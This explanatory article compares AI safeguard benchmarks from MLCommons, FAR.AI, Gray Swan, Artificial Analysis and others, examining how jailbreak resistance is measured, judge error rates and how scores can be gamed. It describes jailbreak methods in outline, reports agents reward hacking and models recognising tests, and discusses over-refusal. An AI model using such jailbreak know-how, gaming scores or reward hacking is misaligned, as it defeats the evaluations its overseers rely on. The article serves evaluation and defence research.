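When MLCommons released its AILuminate safety benchmark in 2024, commentators compared it to car safety ratings. AILuminate gives every system the same prompts, uses an automated judge to assess the answers, and grades each system. But the prompts are ordinary, and a system that refuses a plainly harmful request may still comply when someone tries to get past its safeguards.

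Even results on ordinary prompts were hard to compare when *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) was published. Research it cited had counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models. The UK's AI Safety Institute had recently published results for five models without naming them. *HELM Safety* therefore tested 24 models on the same five safety benchmarks.

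By December 2026, four organisations were publishing comparable results for named models under attack: MLCommons, FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis. Each uses a different unit, and the differences matter more than they might seem to.

### MLCommons and the resilience gap

The Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, which MLCommons published in October 2026, measures how much worse a system does under attack than on plain requests. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, describe the method. It starts from 264 harmful "seed" prompts, 24 in each of 11 categories that range from weapons to defamation. Every system gets each seed as it stands, and then gets it again after the testers have applied known jailbreaks to it. An automated judge decides whether each response is unsafe. The resilience gap is

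$$RG = NVR_{baseline} - NVR_{attack}$$

where $NVR$, the non-violating response rate, is the share of responses that the judge considers safe. Across all the systems, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Safe responses therefore fell from 88.92% to 81.35%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

Almost none of the eight systems had a gap close to that average. The three smaller ones, with up to 31 billion parameters, had a mean gap of about 21 points, so the five larger ones must have averaged roughly zero. Three of those five (Google's Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6) had a negative gap, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points.

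A negative gap may mean that the system detected the attack and refused, which would be good news. It may also mean that the system failed to interpret the altered prompt, or that the judge failed to interpret the response. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell these explanations apart. They add that a system can also do better under attack than without one if it refuses anything resembling a jailbreak, even when the underlying request is harmless.

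A system with a small gap can still be unsafe. If one system gives unsafe responses to 1% of plain requests and 10% under attack, while another gives 25% in both cases, the first has a gap of 9 points and the second has none, but the first is safer in both cases. MLCommons therefore bases its grade on the unsafe rate itself, compared with a reference system. A "good" system gives between half and one and a half times as many unsafe responses as the reference, and a "poor" one gives at least three times as many. Only "excellent" has an absolute threshold, at most 0.1% unsafe. One unsafe response to the 264 plain prompts is 0.38%, so a system can earn "excellent" on those prompts only if it gives no unsafe responses.

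#### How far to trust the percentages

The percentages are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. For violent crimes, the unsafe rate on plain requests was 1.56%, or 3 responses out of 192. Two more unsafe responses would have raised it to 2.6%. MLCommons kept only seed prompts that had drawn an unsafe response from at least two of 12 systems in a trial, so the seeds are not a random sample of harmful requests. The 11.08% is a baseline for measuring the gap, but it is a poor estimate of how often people get unsafe answers in ordinary use.

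The judge's errors are the bigger problem. MLCommons checked the judge against 859 responses that people had labelled. It missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. If they did, even a system that gave only safe responses would be rated 37.9% unsafe, yet the reported unsafe rate under attack was 18.65%. Presumably the labelled responses were harder to judge than typical ones, which include many clear refusals. The judge's accuracy on the full benchmark is therefore unknown, and nobody can use the published error rates to correct the scores.

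Maple and colleagues argue that grading against a reference cancels part of the judge's error, since the same judge assesses every system. This works only for errors that affect all systems equally, and they acknowledge that some errors may vary with the length and format of the response. The human labels have limits too. Nine reviewers labelled a first batch of 40 responses and agreed closely on the final verdict, but one person labelled most of the rest.

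#### Who is in the test, and what stays private

MLCommons chose ten systems by their downloads in the previous month, with at most one per developer in each size class. Two dropped out when the company hosting them changed its service. The remaining eight are all open-weight. MLCommons can run such models without sending its prompts to the developer, and the terms of service of closed models may forbid this kind of testing. For now, the benchmark leaves out the models that most people use through a company's own service, but MLCommons plans to add closed systems later.

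The paper's many authors include people from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia, and two of the eight systems are Google's. A published selection rule limits opportunities for favouritism. Developers got 14 days' notice and could decline publication only if the model's licence or terms prohibited benchmarking, which none did.

MLCommons withholds the attacks, the altered prompts and the make-up of the judge, though authorised reviewers can see them. It also withholds each system's results by category until it can report them with margins of error. That seems right, given how the judge performed.

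One error shows why outside review is useful. MLCommons tested Qwen 2.5 7B with an attack whose prompts had been generated with the help of a version of the same model, so the system's gap may be too large. MLCommons noticed this only after running the test, and calculated that removing the attack would not change the system's grade.

The gap also can't yet be used to measure progress over time. An earlier version of the benchmark, from October 2025, reported a gap of 19.8 points, but it used different systems, seeds, attacks and judge. The three small systems in the new version have about the same average gap as the systems in the old one, so the fall to 7.57 points may come entirely from adding larger systems.

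### FAR.AI and the cost of finding a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI published its first ranking on 29 July 2026. It tests closed models from four leading developers through the developers' own services. It counts only universal jailbreaks because it considers a reusable attack much more dangerous than an occasional lucky answer. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,500 test variants built by combining 67 known elements. A computer assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500.

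Running every variant on every harmful request would have cost too much, so the team filtered them in three stages, separately for each model and each of five domains:

1. The variant faces 8 requests in the domain and must succeed on at least half.
2. Survivors face 24 new requests and must again succeed on at least half.
3. Those that remain face all 72 requests in the domain. A variant that reaches the 75% mark counts as a universal jailbreak.

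The domains are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the requests are technical ones that outside specialists reviewed, and the other half have a more explicit harmful purpose.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
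| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

About 6% of the random variants were universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2% and 46%. The headline cost is based only on the random search, so it probably overstates what a skilled attacker would need to spend on either model.

#### What the dollar figure includes

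The headline cost is FAR.AI's spending on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. It found 63 on Grok 4.5 at $58 each, which implies total spending of about $3,700, and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro at $278 each, which implies about $5,000. Dollars are easier to grasp than a success rate, but the figure depends on the model's price as well as the strength of its safeguards. If a developer doubled its prices, the measured cost per jailbreak would double too, even with the same safeguards.

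This average does not apply to an attacker who needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of trying variants in random order and stopping at the first proven success. They adjust for many successes being near-copies of each other. By this estimate, jailbreaking Grok 4.5 costs from $102 in the chemical domain to $206 in cyber, while jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro costs from $307 to $581.

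The two measures rank the models in the same order but rank the domains differently. Cyber was Grok 4.5's cheapest domain by the simple average, at $24, but by the more careful estimate it was the most expensive of the four domains where FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak. The order of the models is therefore more reliable than a claim about which domain is weakest.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models in the fifth domain, biology. The launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, gives a different impression by saying that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that drew out harmful information in every domain tested. The technical report supports a narrower claim, that $58 was the average cost of a jailbreak that was universal in at least one domain.

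#### What "more than $14,000" means

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI gives a lower bound instead of an estimate. If a universal jailbreak exists, it says, finding one with this method would probably cost more than $14,200. The bound comes from asking how common such jailbreaks could be when a test has found none. Let $p$ be the share of all possible variants that are universal jailbreaks. The chance that $n$ random variants include none is $(1-p)^n$, and setting this to 5% gives

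$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 1,000 variants, $p$ is about 0.3%. If the true share were any higher, the test would have had more than a 95% chance of finding at least one successful variant. An attacker drawing variants at random would therefore need at least 333 tries on average. Multiplying that number by the cost per try gives the bound in dollars.

This is a bound on the average attacker's cost, and a lucky attacker could spend much less. If exactly 0.3% of variants worked, about one attacker in four would succeed within the first 100. The calculation doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the model's replies, because FAR.AI deliberately left such methods out of this version.

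FAR.AI reports the same $14,200 wherever it found nothing, including for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology. The figure is a lower bound that reflects the size of the test, not the strength of a particular model's safeguards, so it gives no reason to rank Claude Fable 5 above GPT-5.6 Sol or the other way round. A test ten times larger that still found nothing would raise the bound roughly tenfold.

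FAR.AI's claim that costs varied "over a hundredfold" depends on these choices. That figure comes from comparing the bound with the $58 average. If the attacker runs the full test on every variant, Grok 4.5's median cost across domains is $925, and the bound is only about 15 times as high. The real ratio could be far larger, because the costs for the two strongest models have no upper limit. The ranking is much more reliable than the ratio, because Timm and colleagues got the same order of models each time they varied the main assumptions.

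#### Jailbreaks that the evaluator missed

A response counts as a successful jailbreak only if three automated checks find that it complies, addresses the original request, and contains enough of the expected harmful content. FAR.AI's staff compared the results with their own hand labels for 600 responses. The evaluator wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks.

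A miss rate of that size matters a lot because a variant must score 75% to pass. If the evaluator catches only 76.4% of successes, a variant that actually works on 90% of requests will score about 69% and fail. On average, a variant would have to work on about 98% of requests to pass. The published counts are therefore probably too low.

The evaluator's miss rate for biology was 33%, so even a variant that worked every time would score only about 67% on average. Some of the clean result in biology could come from these misses. But the misses are probably not spread evenly, since ten of the expert variants passed the biology test against the older Grok 4.3 under the same rules. All four services also blocked most plain biology requests before the model could answer. The better protection is probably real, although the test can't establish how much better it is.

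Timm and colleagues argue that missed jailbreaks do not affect comparisons between models. The evidence supports this for the two weaker developers, because the evaluator missed similar shares of jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 (23.0%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%). The labelled sample contained no confirmed jailbreaks of Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, so the claim can't be checked for them. The evaluator also doesn't check whether a harmful answer is correct, so the score measures willingness to help more directly than real danger.

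#### A floor

FAR.AI published the ranking together with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, developers must withstand common, accessible attacks using defences that others have already published and deployed. Failing is strong evidence that a developer has left out defences it could have used, but passing is much weaker evidence of security, because the standard does not cover adaptive attacks, many kinds of harm, or models that act through tools instead of answering in text.

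This makes low scores on the leaderboard more informative than high ones, as in a crash test that nearly every good car passes. FAR.AI says it will add models as developers release them and revise the standard as attacks and defences change. It redacted the details of successful attacks and gave the companies the full report before publication. Governments, safety institutes, developers and established researchers can request the full report.

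### Gray Swan and the chance of a break per attempt

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). Two of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measure safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons. These two each cover 54 models, many more than FAR.AI's ranking does.

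Gray Swan collects attacks from people through public contests, where it tests models anonymously, and uses the successful attacks in its benchmarks. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company has paid out more than $1 million in prizes and that the contest it relaunched in October offers another $300,000. Attacks that people devised to win money are probably closer to real misuse than random combinations are, though they may work better on the models in the contest than on others.

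The score is the chance of a break within one attempt. The table gives it for the three newest models on the tracker's front page that have results on both benchmarks. It also uses the biological score, $p$, to calculate the chance of at least one break in $k$ attempts, $1-(1-p)^k$, assuming every attempt has the same independent chance.

| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Biological, one attempt | Biological, 10 attempts | Biological, 50 attempts |
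|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 25% | 77% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 29% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 47% | 96% |

The last two columns overstate the risk from most attackers, because attempts aren't fully independent. In the contest described earlier, about three quarters of people never broke through. But the columns may understate the risk from someone with a good method.

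In a contest that ended on 27 November, break rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates are not directly comparable with the benchmark figures, because the contestants chose their own attacks and could adapt them during the contest.

Gray Swan keeps the test items private, publishes a list of changes, and invites readers to report errors. It also has a commercial interest in AI security. On 2 December it added results on another benchmark for a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so it is apparently rating its own product alongside other companies' models. It has published an independence policy, but the Cygnet results still warrant more caution than the rest.

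#### Safety results about something else

Most of the launch coverage was about subjects other than misuse safeguards. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported large differences in how models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. Faisal's article concerns reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task properly. GPT-6.2 Astra engaged in reward hacking in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

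Those failures occur when an agent is working for an honest user, whereas a misuse safeguard is meant to stop a dishonest user from getting what they ask for. A model could be excellent at avoiding those failures and poor at stopping misuse, so a headline about its "safety rank" means little unless readers know which of the 17 benchmarks the rank came from.

### Artificial Analysis and the value of answering

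FAR.AI's and Gray Swan's misuse tests don't penalise a model for refusing harmless requests. When FAR.AI sent its harmful requests without any jailbreak, Claude Fable 5's service blocked all of them before the model could reply. Blocking them was correct, but the test contains no harmless requests, so it can't show whether the filter would also block a chemistry student's homework questions.

The Safety Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched on the same day as Gray Swan's tracker and covers 56 models. It combines four public evaluations with one that the company developed to test whether refusals hold under common attacks. Each model gets harmful and harmless requests of the same type. The score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests it refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals.

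Suppose a score were a weighted average in which refusing harmful requests counted twice as much as answering harmless ones. A model that refused everything would score 67. A model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 60% of harmless ones would score 86, as would one that refused 80% and answered 98%. For a company choosing a customer-service assistant, the model that answers 98% might be the better product. For anybody worried about weapons, the model that refuses 99% is clearly better, because it lets through 1% of harmful requests instead of 20%. A combined score is useful for choosing a product, but someone concerned with misuse needs the two parts separately.

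Artificial Analysis limits the index to harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaves out areas such as bias, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, which makes the refusal rate easier to interpret. But four of the five evaluations are public, so developers can train on similar material. The company worked with Nvidia and Microsoft on the list of risks behind the index and had support from others, including Gray Swan. Nvidia makes models as well as chips, and Gray Swan publishes its own score, so the programmes are not completely independent of the industry or of each other.

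SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, has a benchmark called BioTIER with 542 biology prompts, written by specialists with doctorates and sorted into three levels of risk (*Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, 2026). SecureBio reports separate scores for the share of hazardous prompts that a model refuses and the share of benign prompts that it answers.

SecureBio has also begun to repeat the test on models from ten developers after release. Between 6 October and 5 November 2026, most scores barely changed, but one Anthropic model's score for answering benign prompts rose from about 37% to 57%. Every score for a hosted model therefore needs a test date, because an old score may describe safeguards that are no longer in place.

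### Grades for companies and for single jailbreaks

The Future of Life Institute's index grades companies, and its grades are easy to confuse with safeguard scores. A company could earn a good grade for its policies and still sell a model with weak safeguards, or the reverse. The index is useful for judging whether a company is likely to find and fix problems, but not for deciding whether a particular model resists attack.

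In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI developers set up, proposed a scale for the severity of a single jailbreak. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how widely it works, and how easy it is to use. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares the scale to CVSS, the standard scale for rating software flaws. It is closer to rating the seriousness of a car defect than to giving a car a star rating.

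Rankings and severity scales could support each other. FAR.AI counts every universal jailbreak equally, whether it works in one domain or four. If the testers also graded each jailbreak for severity, a reader could tell a model with many minor weaknesses from one with a single very serious weakness. But a severity scale can't replace a ranking, because a developer that searches harder for jailbreaks will usually find and report more of them.

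### Where the rankings can be compared

Car buyers can check IIHS ratings against the federal stars, but buyers of AI systems currently have little basis for checking one programme's ranking against another's, because the programmes have tested few of the same models. MLCommons tested only open-weight systems and FAR.AI ranked only closed ones, so they have no model in common. Gray Swan's newest results cover later models than those FAR.AI ranked. The programmes also define failure differently.

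| Programme | What the attacker gets to try | What counts as failure | Are harmless requests part of the score? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons | One message, using fixed known attacks | Any response judged unsafe | No | Maple and colleagues |
| FAR.AI | 1,500 fixed variants, some with scripted follow-ups | An attack that works on three quarters of a domain | No | Timm and colleagues |
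| Gray Swan, misuse benchmarks | Single messages and conversations, using attacks from contests | A break within one attempt | No | Gray Swan |
| Artificial Analysis | Plain requests and common attacks | Answering harmful requests or refusing harmless ones | Yes | Artificial Analysis |

#### OpenAI and Google

FAR.AI and Gray Swan both found Google's models easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's. FAR.AI found 18 universal jailbreaks by random search for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Gray Swan's benchmarks, Gemini 4 Neon breaks more often than either GPT-6.2 model. Since the two sets of models are several months apart, this agreement is some evidence that the difference between the companies has lasted, but it is not evidence about any single model.

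The two sources differ on the size of the gap. FAR.AI's lower bound on the cost for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 50 times its cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Gray Swan's figures, Gemini 4 Neon's rate is about four times GPT-6.2 Astra's for chemical weapons and about twice as high for biological ones. Google may have improved its safeguards in the meantime, but a threshold alone can produce a contrast like this. FAR.AI records a universal jailbreak if the most effective attack on a model works on 80% of requests, but records nothing if it works on 70%. The rate per attempt would be nearly the same in both cases.

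Biology shows the opposite effect. FAR.AI could not distinguish between the two companies because neither model had a universal jailbreak, while Gray Swan's break rate for Gemini 4 Neon is more than twice its rate for GPT-6.2 Astra. Both results can be correct, because an attack that works only occasionally raises Gray Swan's rate but does not reach FAR.AI's threshold.

#### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

DeepSeek-V4-Pro looks robust in MLCommons' test, where it gave fewer unsafe responses when attacked than when given plain requests. FAR.AI did not rank the model, but used a jailbroken copy of it to draft harmful requests and to produce sample answers for scoring other models. The copy complied often enough for FAR.AI to build its scoring guides from those answers.

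These facts are compatible because MLCommons allows the attacker one message, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also interfere with how it runs. MLCommons' score is a reasonable guide for a business that offers the model to customers through a text box, but it is of very little use for judging what someone could do with the model on their own computer. Artificial Analysis comes closer to the second situation by running open-weight models without separate safety filters, though it still attacks them only with prompts.

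#### One model with and without its filters

A result can depend heavily on which layer of protection is tested. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of the model with different safeguards switched on. On one set of hazardous biology requests, every version with the full safeguards refused, but an early version without the separate filters rarely did. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the set even with the filters off.

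A score for the whole service would have been perfect both before and after that repair. The repair still matters because a model that refuses by itself is a second defence if an attacker gets past the filters. Gray Swan reports a 2.9% break rate for biological misuse on the released model. This doesn't contradict SecureBio's result, because Gray Swan was attacking the safeguards with jailbreaks, while SecureBio was checking whether the model refused a particular task.

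A score for the full service, if it is recent, is more relevant than scores for individual layers when choosing between hosted models. A regulator who wants to know how much the safeguards depend on a single filter needs separate results for each layer, as does a company that plans to run the model behind its own filters.

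## Applying the same checks to AI safeguard scores

Most AI safeguard scores are only months old, so researchers can't check them as thoroughly as they have checked crash-test ratings. One line of models has improved a lot since testers published its poor scores, but publication is only one of several possible reasons. Nobody seems to have shown yet that models with better scores are involved in less misuse. Developers also have more ways to game these tests than carmakers do, and some models now recognise when they are being tested, though nobody intended this.

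### What developers did about published findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center dated 18 November 2026, provides the broadest evidence. It collected 1,120 findings about leading models from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. It classed 211 of these as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Developers gave no specific and proportionate public response to 154 (86%) of the 179 that met the study's criteria for significant risk.

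A specific fix, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, counted as a response only if the company documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding. A developer that fixed a weakness without telling anyone, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluators, was counted as not having responded. Companies met this standard for 25 of the 179 findings (14%), so the share they actually fixed could be anywhere from 14% to 100%.

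Developers have reason to keep quiet about a repair, because announcing it can show attackers where the weakness was and prompt them to look for others nearby. A lot of testing also happens in private. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI spent several months in 2025 working with Britain's AI Security Institute to test and improve its safeguards against biological misuse, and that Anthropic gave American and British government researchers access to its models and its jailbreak filters. Repairs from such work may never appear beside a published finding.

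But a company's silence sometimes does mean it has done nothing. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (*Security Stress Test*, 2026) tried a jailbreak on DeepSeek-V4-Pro that somebody had already shared on social media for the previous model, V3.2. It worked unmodified on every harmful request. Retesting showed whether the jailbreak had been fixed, which searching company announcements could not. IIHS could likewise crash the next version of a car without waiting for the maker to explain what it had changed.

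The study covers evaluation reports of every kind, and most of them don't rank competitors. A bad finding about one model is easier to ignore than a table in which rivals withstand the same attacks, so the response rate for rankings might be higher than 14%. Governments have also applied little pressure. The researchers found documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action. They suggest formal rules for response, repair and follow-up, like those for food, drugs and finance.

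### Grok before and after the July ranking

FAR.AI's July 2026 results provide a baseline for judging the ranking's effect, because they compare two versions of xAI's Grok that were both released before the ranking. Timm and colleagues found that expert-designed attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the newer model had about as many as the older one or more, and random search found more overall. So xAI had fixed one serious weakness before the ranking came out, while the rest of its safeguards had not improved. Anthropic's and OpenAI's previous models had no universal jailbreaks either, so the ranking can't explain the two best results.

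A second index covers Grok over a longer period. F5 Labs, part of a company that sells security products, scores models on how well they resist common attacks. Grok 4.3 scored 70.28, and Grok 4.5 scored 45.20, the lowest on the leaderboard in August 2026. By November, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranked Grok 4.7 third, with 93.31.

Grok's score rose 48 points soon after two public rankings had put Grok 4.5 last, as one would hope if publication works. The scale also seems fairly stable, since Claude Sonnet 5 scored 97.62 in August and 98.00 in November. But F5 was already publishing its index when xAI released Grok 4.5, which still got the lowest score. The gain over Grok 4.3 is also only 23 points, because part of the rise recovers what Grok 4.5 had lost. If safeguards vary a lot between releases, a better release will usually follow a very bad one whether or not anyone publishes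 a score.

F5 may also have changed its procedure. It lists the newer model as "Grok 4.7 High", which refers to a specific setting, and Claude Opus 5's capability figure apparently fell from 56.3% to 50.8% between the two editions.

Governments were pressing xAI around the same time. *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* (Rozen and Godoy) reports that the US government expanded its testing of unreleased models to include all three companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that xAI and four other developers published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. These frameworks are policies, so they don't prove that any safeguard improved, but the deadlines may also have led xAI to work on its safeguards.

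Running FAR.AI's July attacks unchanged on a later Grok model would remove the doubts about F5's procedure. Separating the effect of publication from other influences would also require similar models that nobody had ranked, and the leading developers provide almost none.

Developers' statements are less informative than retests. In spring 2026 GAO, Congress's audit office, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most used AI platforms. It publicly released its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, on 18 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), all four produced feasible attack plans, each in under 12 hours. Company officials generally said that they would keep improving safety, which would not count as a response under the Belfer Center's definition. But GAO labelled the results Platform A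 to Platform D, so no company had to answer publicly for its own. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls outside tests critical to safety, but this doesn't show what OpenAI does when one goes badly.

### Who would switch supplier

Publishers mostly have business customers in mind. The companies that supported the launch of the Artificial Analysis index include Cisco, CrowdStrike and NetApp, which sell technology to other businesses. Ubicloud, a cloud provider, has published its own comparison of models, in which Claude Opus 4.8 scored 94.95 overall, Kimi K2.6 93.77 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 78.90. So at least some sellers believe customers care about these scores.

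However, these customers care mostly about risks to themselves. Three of the five things Ubicloud's total covers (attacks hidden in the material a model reads, leaks of private data, and factual mistakes) mainly hurt the business using the model. A law firm that uses a model to summarise contracts loses nothing if a stranger uses the same model to plan an attack. The firm may even be worse off switching to a model with stricter safeguards, if that model refuses to summarise evidence from a criminal case. The exception is a business that offers a chatbot to the public under its own name, since it could face bad publicity or a lawsuit if the chatbot helped a criminal.

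Governments have a better reason than private customers to use safeguard scores when they buy, because misuse harms their own citizens. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposes a procurement rule that could work even if no private customer cared about the scores, as long as government contracts were valuable enough to the developer and officials did not grant exceptions for the most capable model.

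Insurers made a big difference for cars because the companies that fund IIHS pay when people are hurt. The link is weaker in AI because a hospital's cyber insurer pays for an attack whichever model the attacker used, and it can't reduce that risk by persuading the hospital to switch suppliers. An insurer that covers a developer against claims from victims would have a reason to charge more for weak safeguards, but only if courts were likely to hold the developer liable. There is some interest from the insurance side, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge developers' safety claims, lists the AI Underwriting Company among its contributors' organisations.

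Regulators can require a repair or restrict a model without having to switch supplier. They currently look like a more promising audience than customers, although only one of 211 findings led to binding action. There is no public evidence yet that any large buyer has changed models because of a safeguard score.

### Whether a better score means less misuse

Serious AI misuse is much rarer than car crashes, and the people responsible try to hide it. It is also hard to know what the model contributed, since an attacker might have managed without it or found the same help elsewhere.

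Even a well-documented case of misuse may not be traceable to one model. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a February 2026 attack in which someone with little skill used several commercial AI services to exploit basic security gaps on a large scale. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, cites two other cases in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. Google disrupted an attacker who had used AI to find and exploit a previously unknown software flaw, and Cambridge researchers found that members of Boko Haram used language models for work on explosives and taught one another how to jailbreak them. These cases show that misuse happens and that some dangerous people bother to jailbreak models, but not that attackers succeed more often with low-scoring models.

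Testing whether models with better safeguard scores are misused less would take many incidents. Suppose two models have equally many users, and the one with the better score has half the rate of misuse and therefore accounts for a third of the incidents. Investigators would need about 70 incidents, each traced to one of the two models, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even split. Public incident databases contain far more than 70 entries, but they rely heavily on news stories, which often don't name the model or explain how the attacker got past its safeguards.

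Developers know more about misuse than outsiders do because they can examine the accounts, and several publish reports on misuse they have stopped. But comparing these reports across companies could make the safer model look worse, because a developer that looks harder finds more misuse. If one company catches 8 of 10 serious misusers and another catches 6 of 30, the published counts are 8 and 6.

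Attackers who try several services allow a better comparison, like the one researchers made between two cars in the same crash. If investigators of the February attack could establish which services refused and which helped, they could compare services that faced an attacker with the same skill and aims. The order in which the attacker tried the services would matter, because an attacker learns from each refusal and may stop after the first success. Developers would also have to share records about the same person, which raises privacy problems. Still, a few dozen such cases would probably be more informative than hundreds of separate reports.

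#### Agreement between tests

Until such records exist, the main evidence is agreement between independent tests. FAR.AI and F5 both put Claude Fable 5 at or near the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. In FAR.AI's results, ten combinations of model and domain ranked in almost the same order under random and expert-designed attacks, with a rank correlation of 0.93. However, both sets of attacks used the same building blocks, and only the two weaker models were included, which weakens this support.

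Results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro vary widely between tests. It scored 93.5 for jailbreak resistance in Ubicloud's comparison, which used public benchmarks, and it also did well in MLCommons' test. But Struppek and colleagues jailbroke it in 98% to 100% of attempts in every domain, even though it had refused all of their harmful requests when asked directly. They used DeepSeek's official service, and the public jailbreak needed only an ordinary prompt, so the difference in results does not depend on attackers downloading the model and interfering with how it runs. The two good scores are therefore little reassurance to a business that offers the model through a text box.

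GAO's covert tests got usable plans from ChatGPT and Claude in the spring, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in either company's models that summer, including the previous versions. Both results could be right even if the models were the same, which they may not have been. GAO's investigators needed one plan and had hours to get it, while FAR.AI counted only fixed attacks that worked on three quarters of a domain. GAO's task is closer to what a real attacker does, so its result is a reason to doubt that a top score on FAR.AI's ranking means a determined person would fail. Because GAO did not name the platforms in its results, nobody outside GAO can check whether those with better scores at least took longer to break.

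### Raising the score without lowering the risk

The simplest way to game a safeguard test is to train the model to refuse well-known attacks. Timm and colleagues say that developers patch widely circulated attacks, so they adapted published ideas instead of copying the wording. Their 67 building blocks allow more than 100 million valid combinations, which is too many for a developer to block individually, but a developer could train against all 67 blocks. This would improve protection against common attacks, much as strengthening the driver's side of a car improves protection on that side, but it might do little against other attacks.

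A tester can check whether a developer has tuned a model to the test by running three sets of attacks: well-known ones word for word, the same ideas in new wording, and ideas that no earlier version of the test included. A model that resists the first set but fails the second has learned particular phrases. If it fails only the third, its developer has fixed known kinds of attack. That protection is broader, but the model is still weaker than its score suggests.

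DeepSeek's model did well on public benchmarks and far worse elsewhere, perhaps because the public benchmarks used weaker attacks. Training on known attacks could also produce this gap, but a developer doing that would probably have blocked a widely shared jailbreak, which still worked on DeepSeek's next model.

#### Refusing whatever looks like a test

A model can also earn a good score by refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak. Testers can check for this by writing harmless requests in the form of jailbreaks. If a model consistently refuses requests for a bread recipe written this way, it is reacting to the form. An ordinary over-refusal test wouldn't detect this because its harmless requests are worded normally.

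Blocking messages that look like jailbreaks has some value, because it stops attackers who use those forms and affects few honest users. But the score is misleading when attackers can easily avoid those forms. A second variation therefore keeps the harmful request and removes the features that the tester suspects the model has learned to react to. If the break rate rises sharply, the high score depended on those features.

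#### Choosing which version gets the score

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues studied Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between two anonymous answers. They found that some companies had tested many versions in private and published only the results they liked. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

Choosing the best of 27 versions raises the score even if all are equally good, because their results will differ by chance. On average, the best result will be about two standard errors better than the true rate. With a true break rate of 5% and 500 attempts per version, the standard error is about one percentage point, so the company could publish a rate of about 3% without making any version safer.

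Safeguard programmes limit this by choosing the models themselves. FAR.AI, for example, tests through services developers already sell. A developer could still treat a tester's account differently, for instance by switching on stricter filters. Repeating the test from new accounts that the developer can't link to the tester would expose this, just as buying a car from a dealer avoids a specially prepared one. GAO's covert approach was similar. The anonymity in Gray Swan's contests doesn't prevent special treatment of testers, because it only hides the model's name from the contestants.

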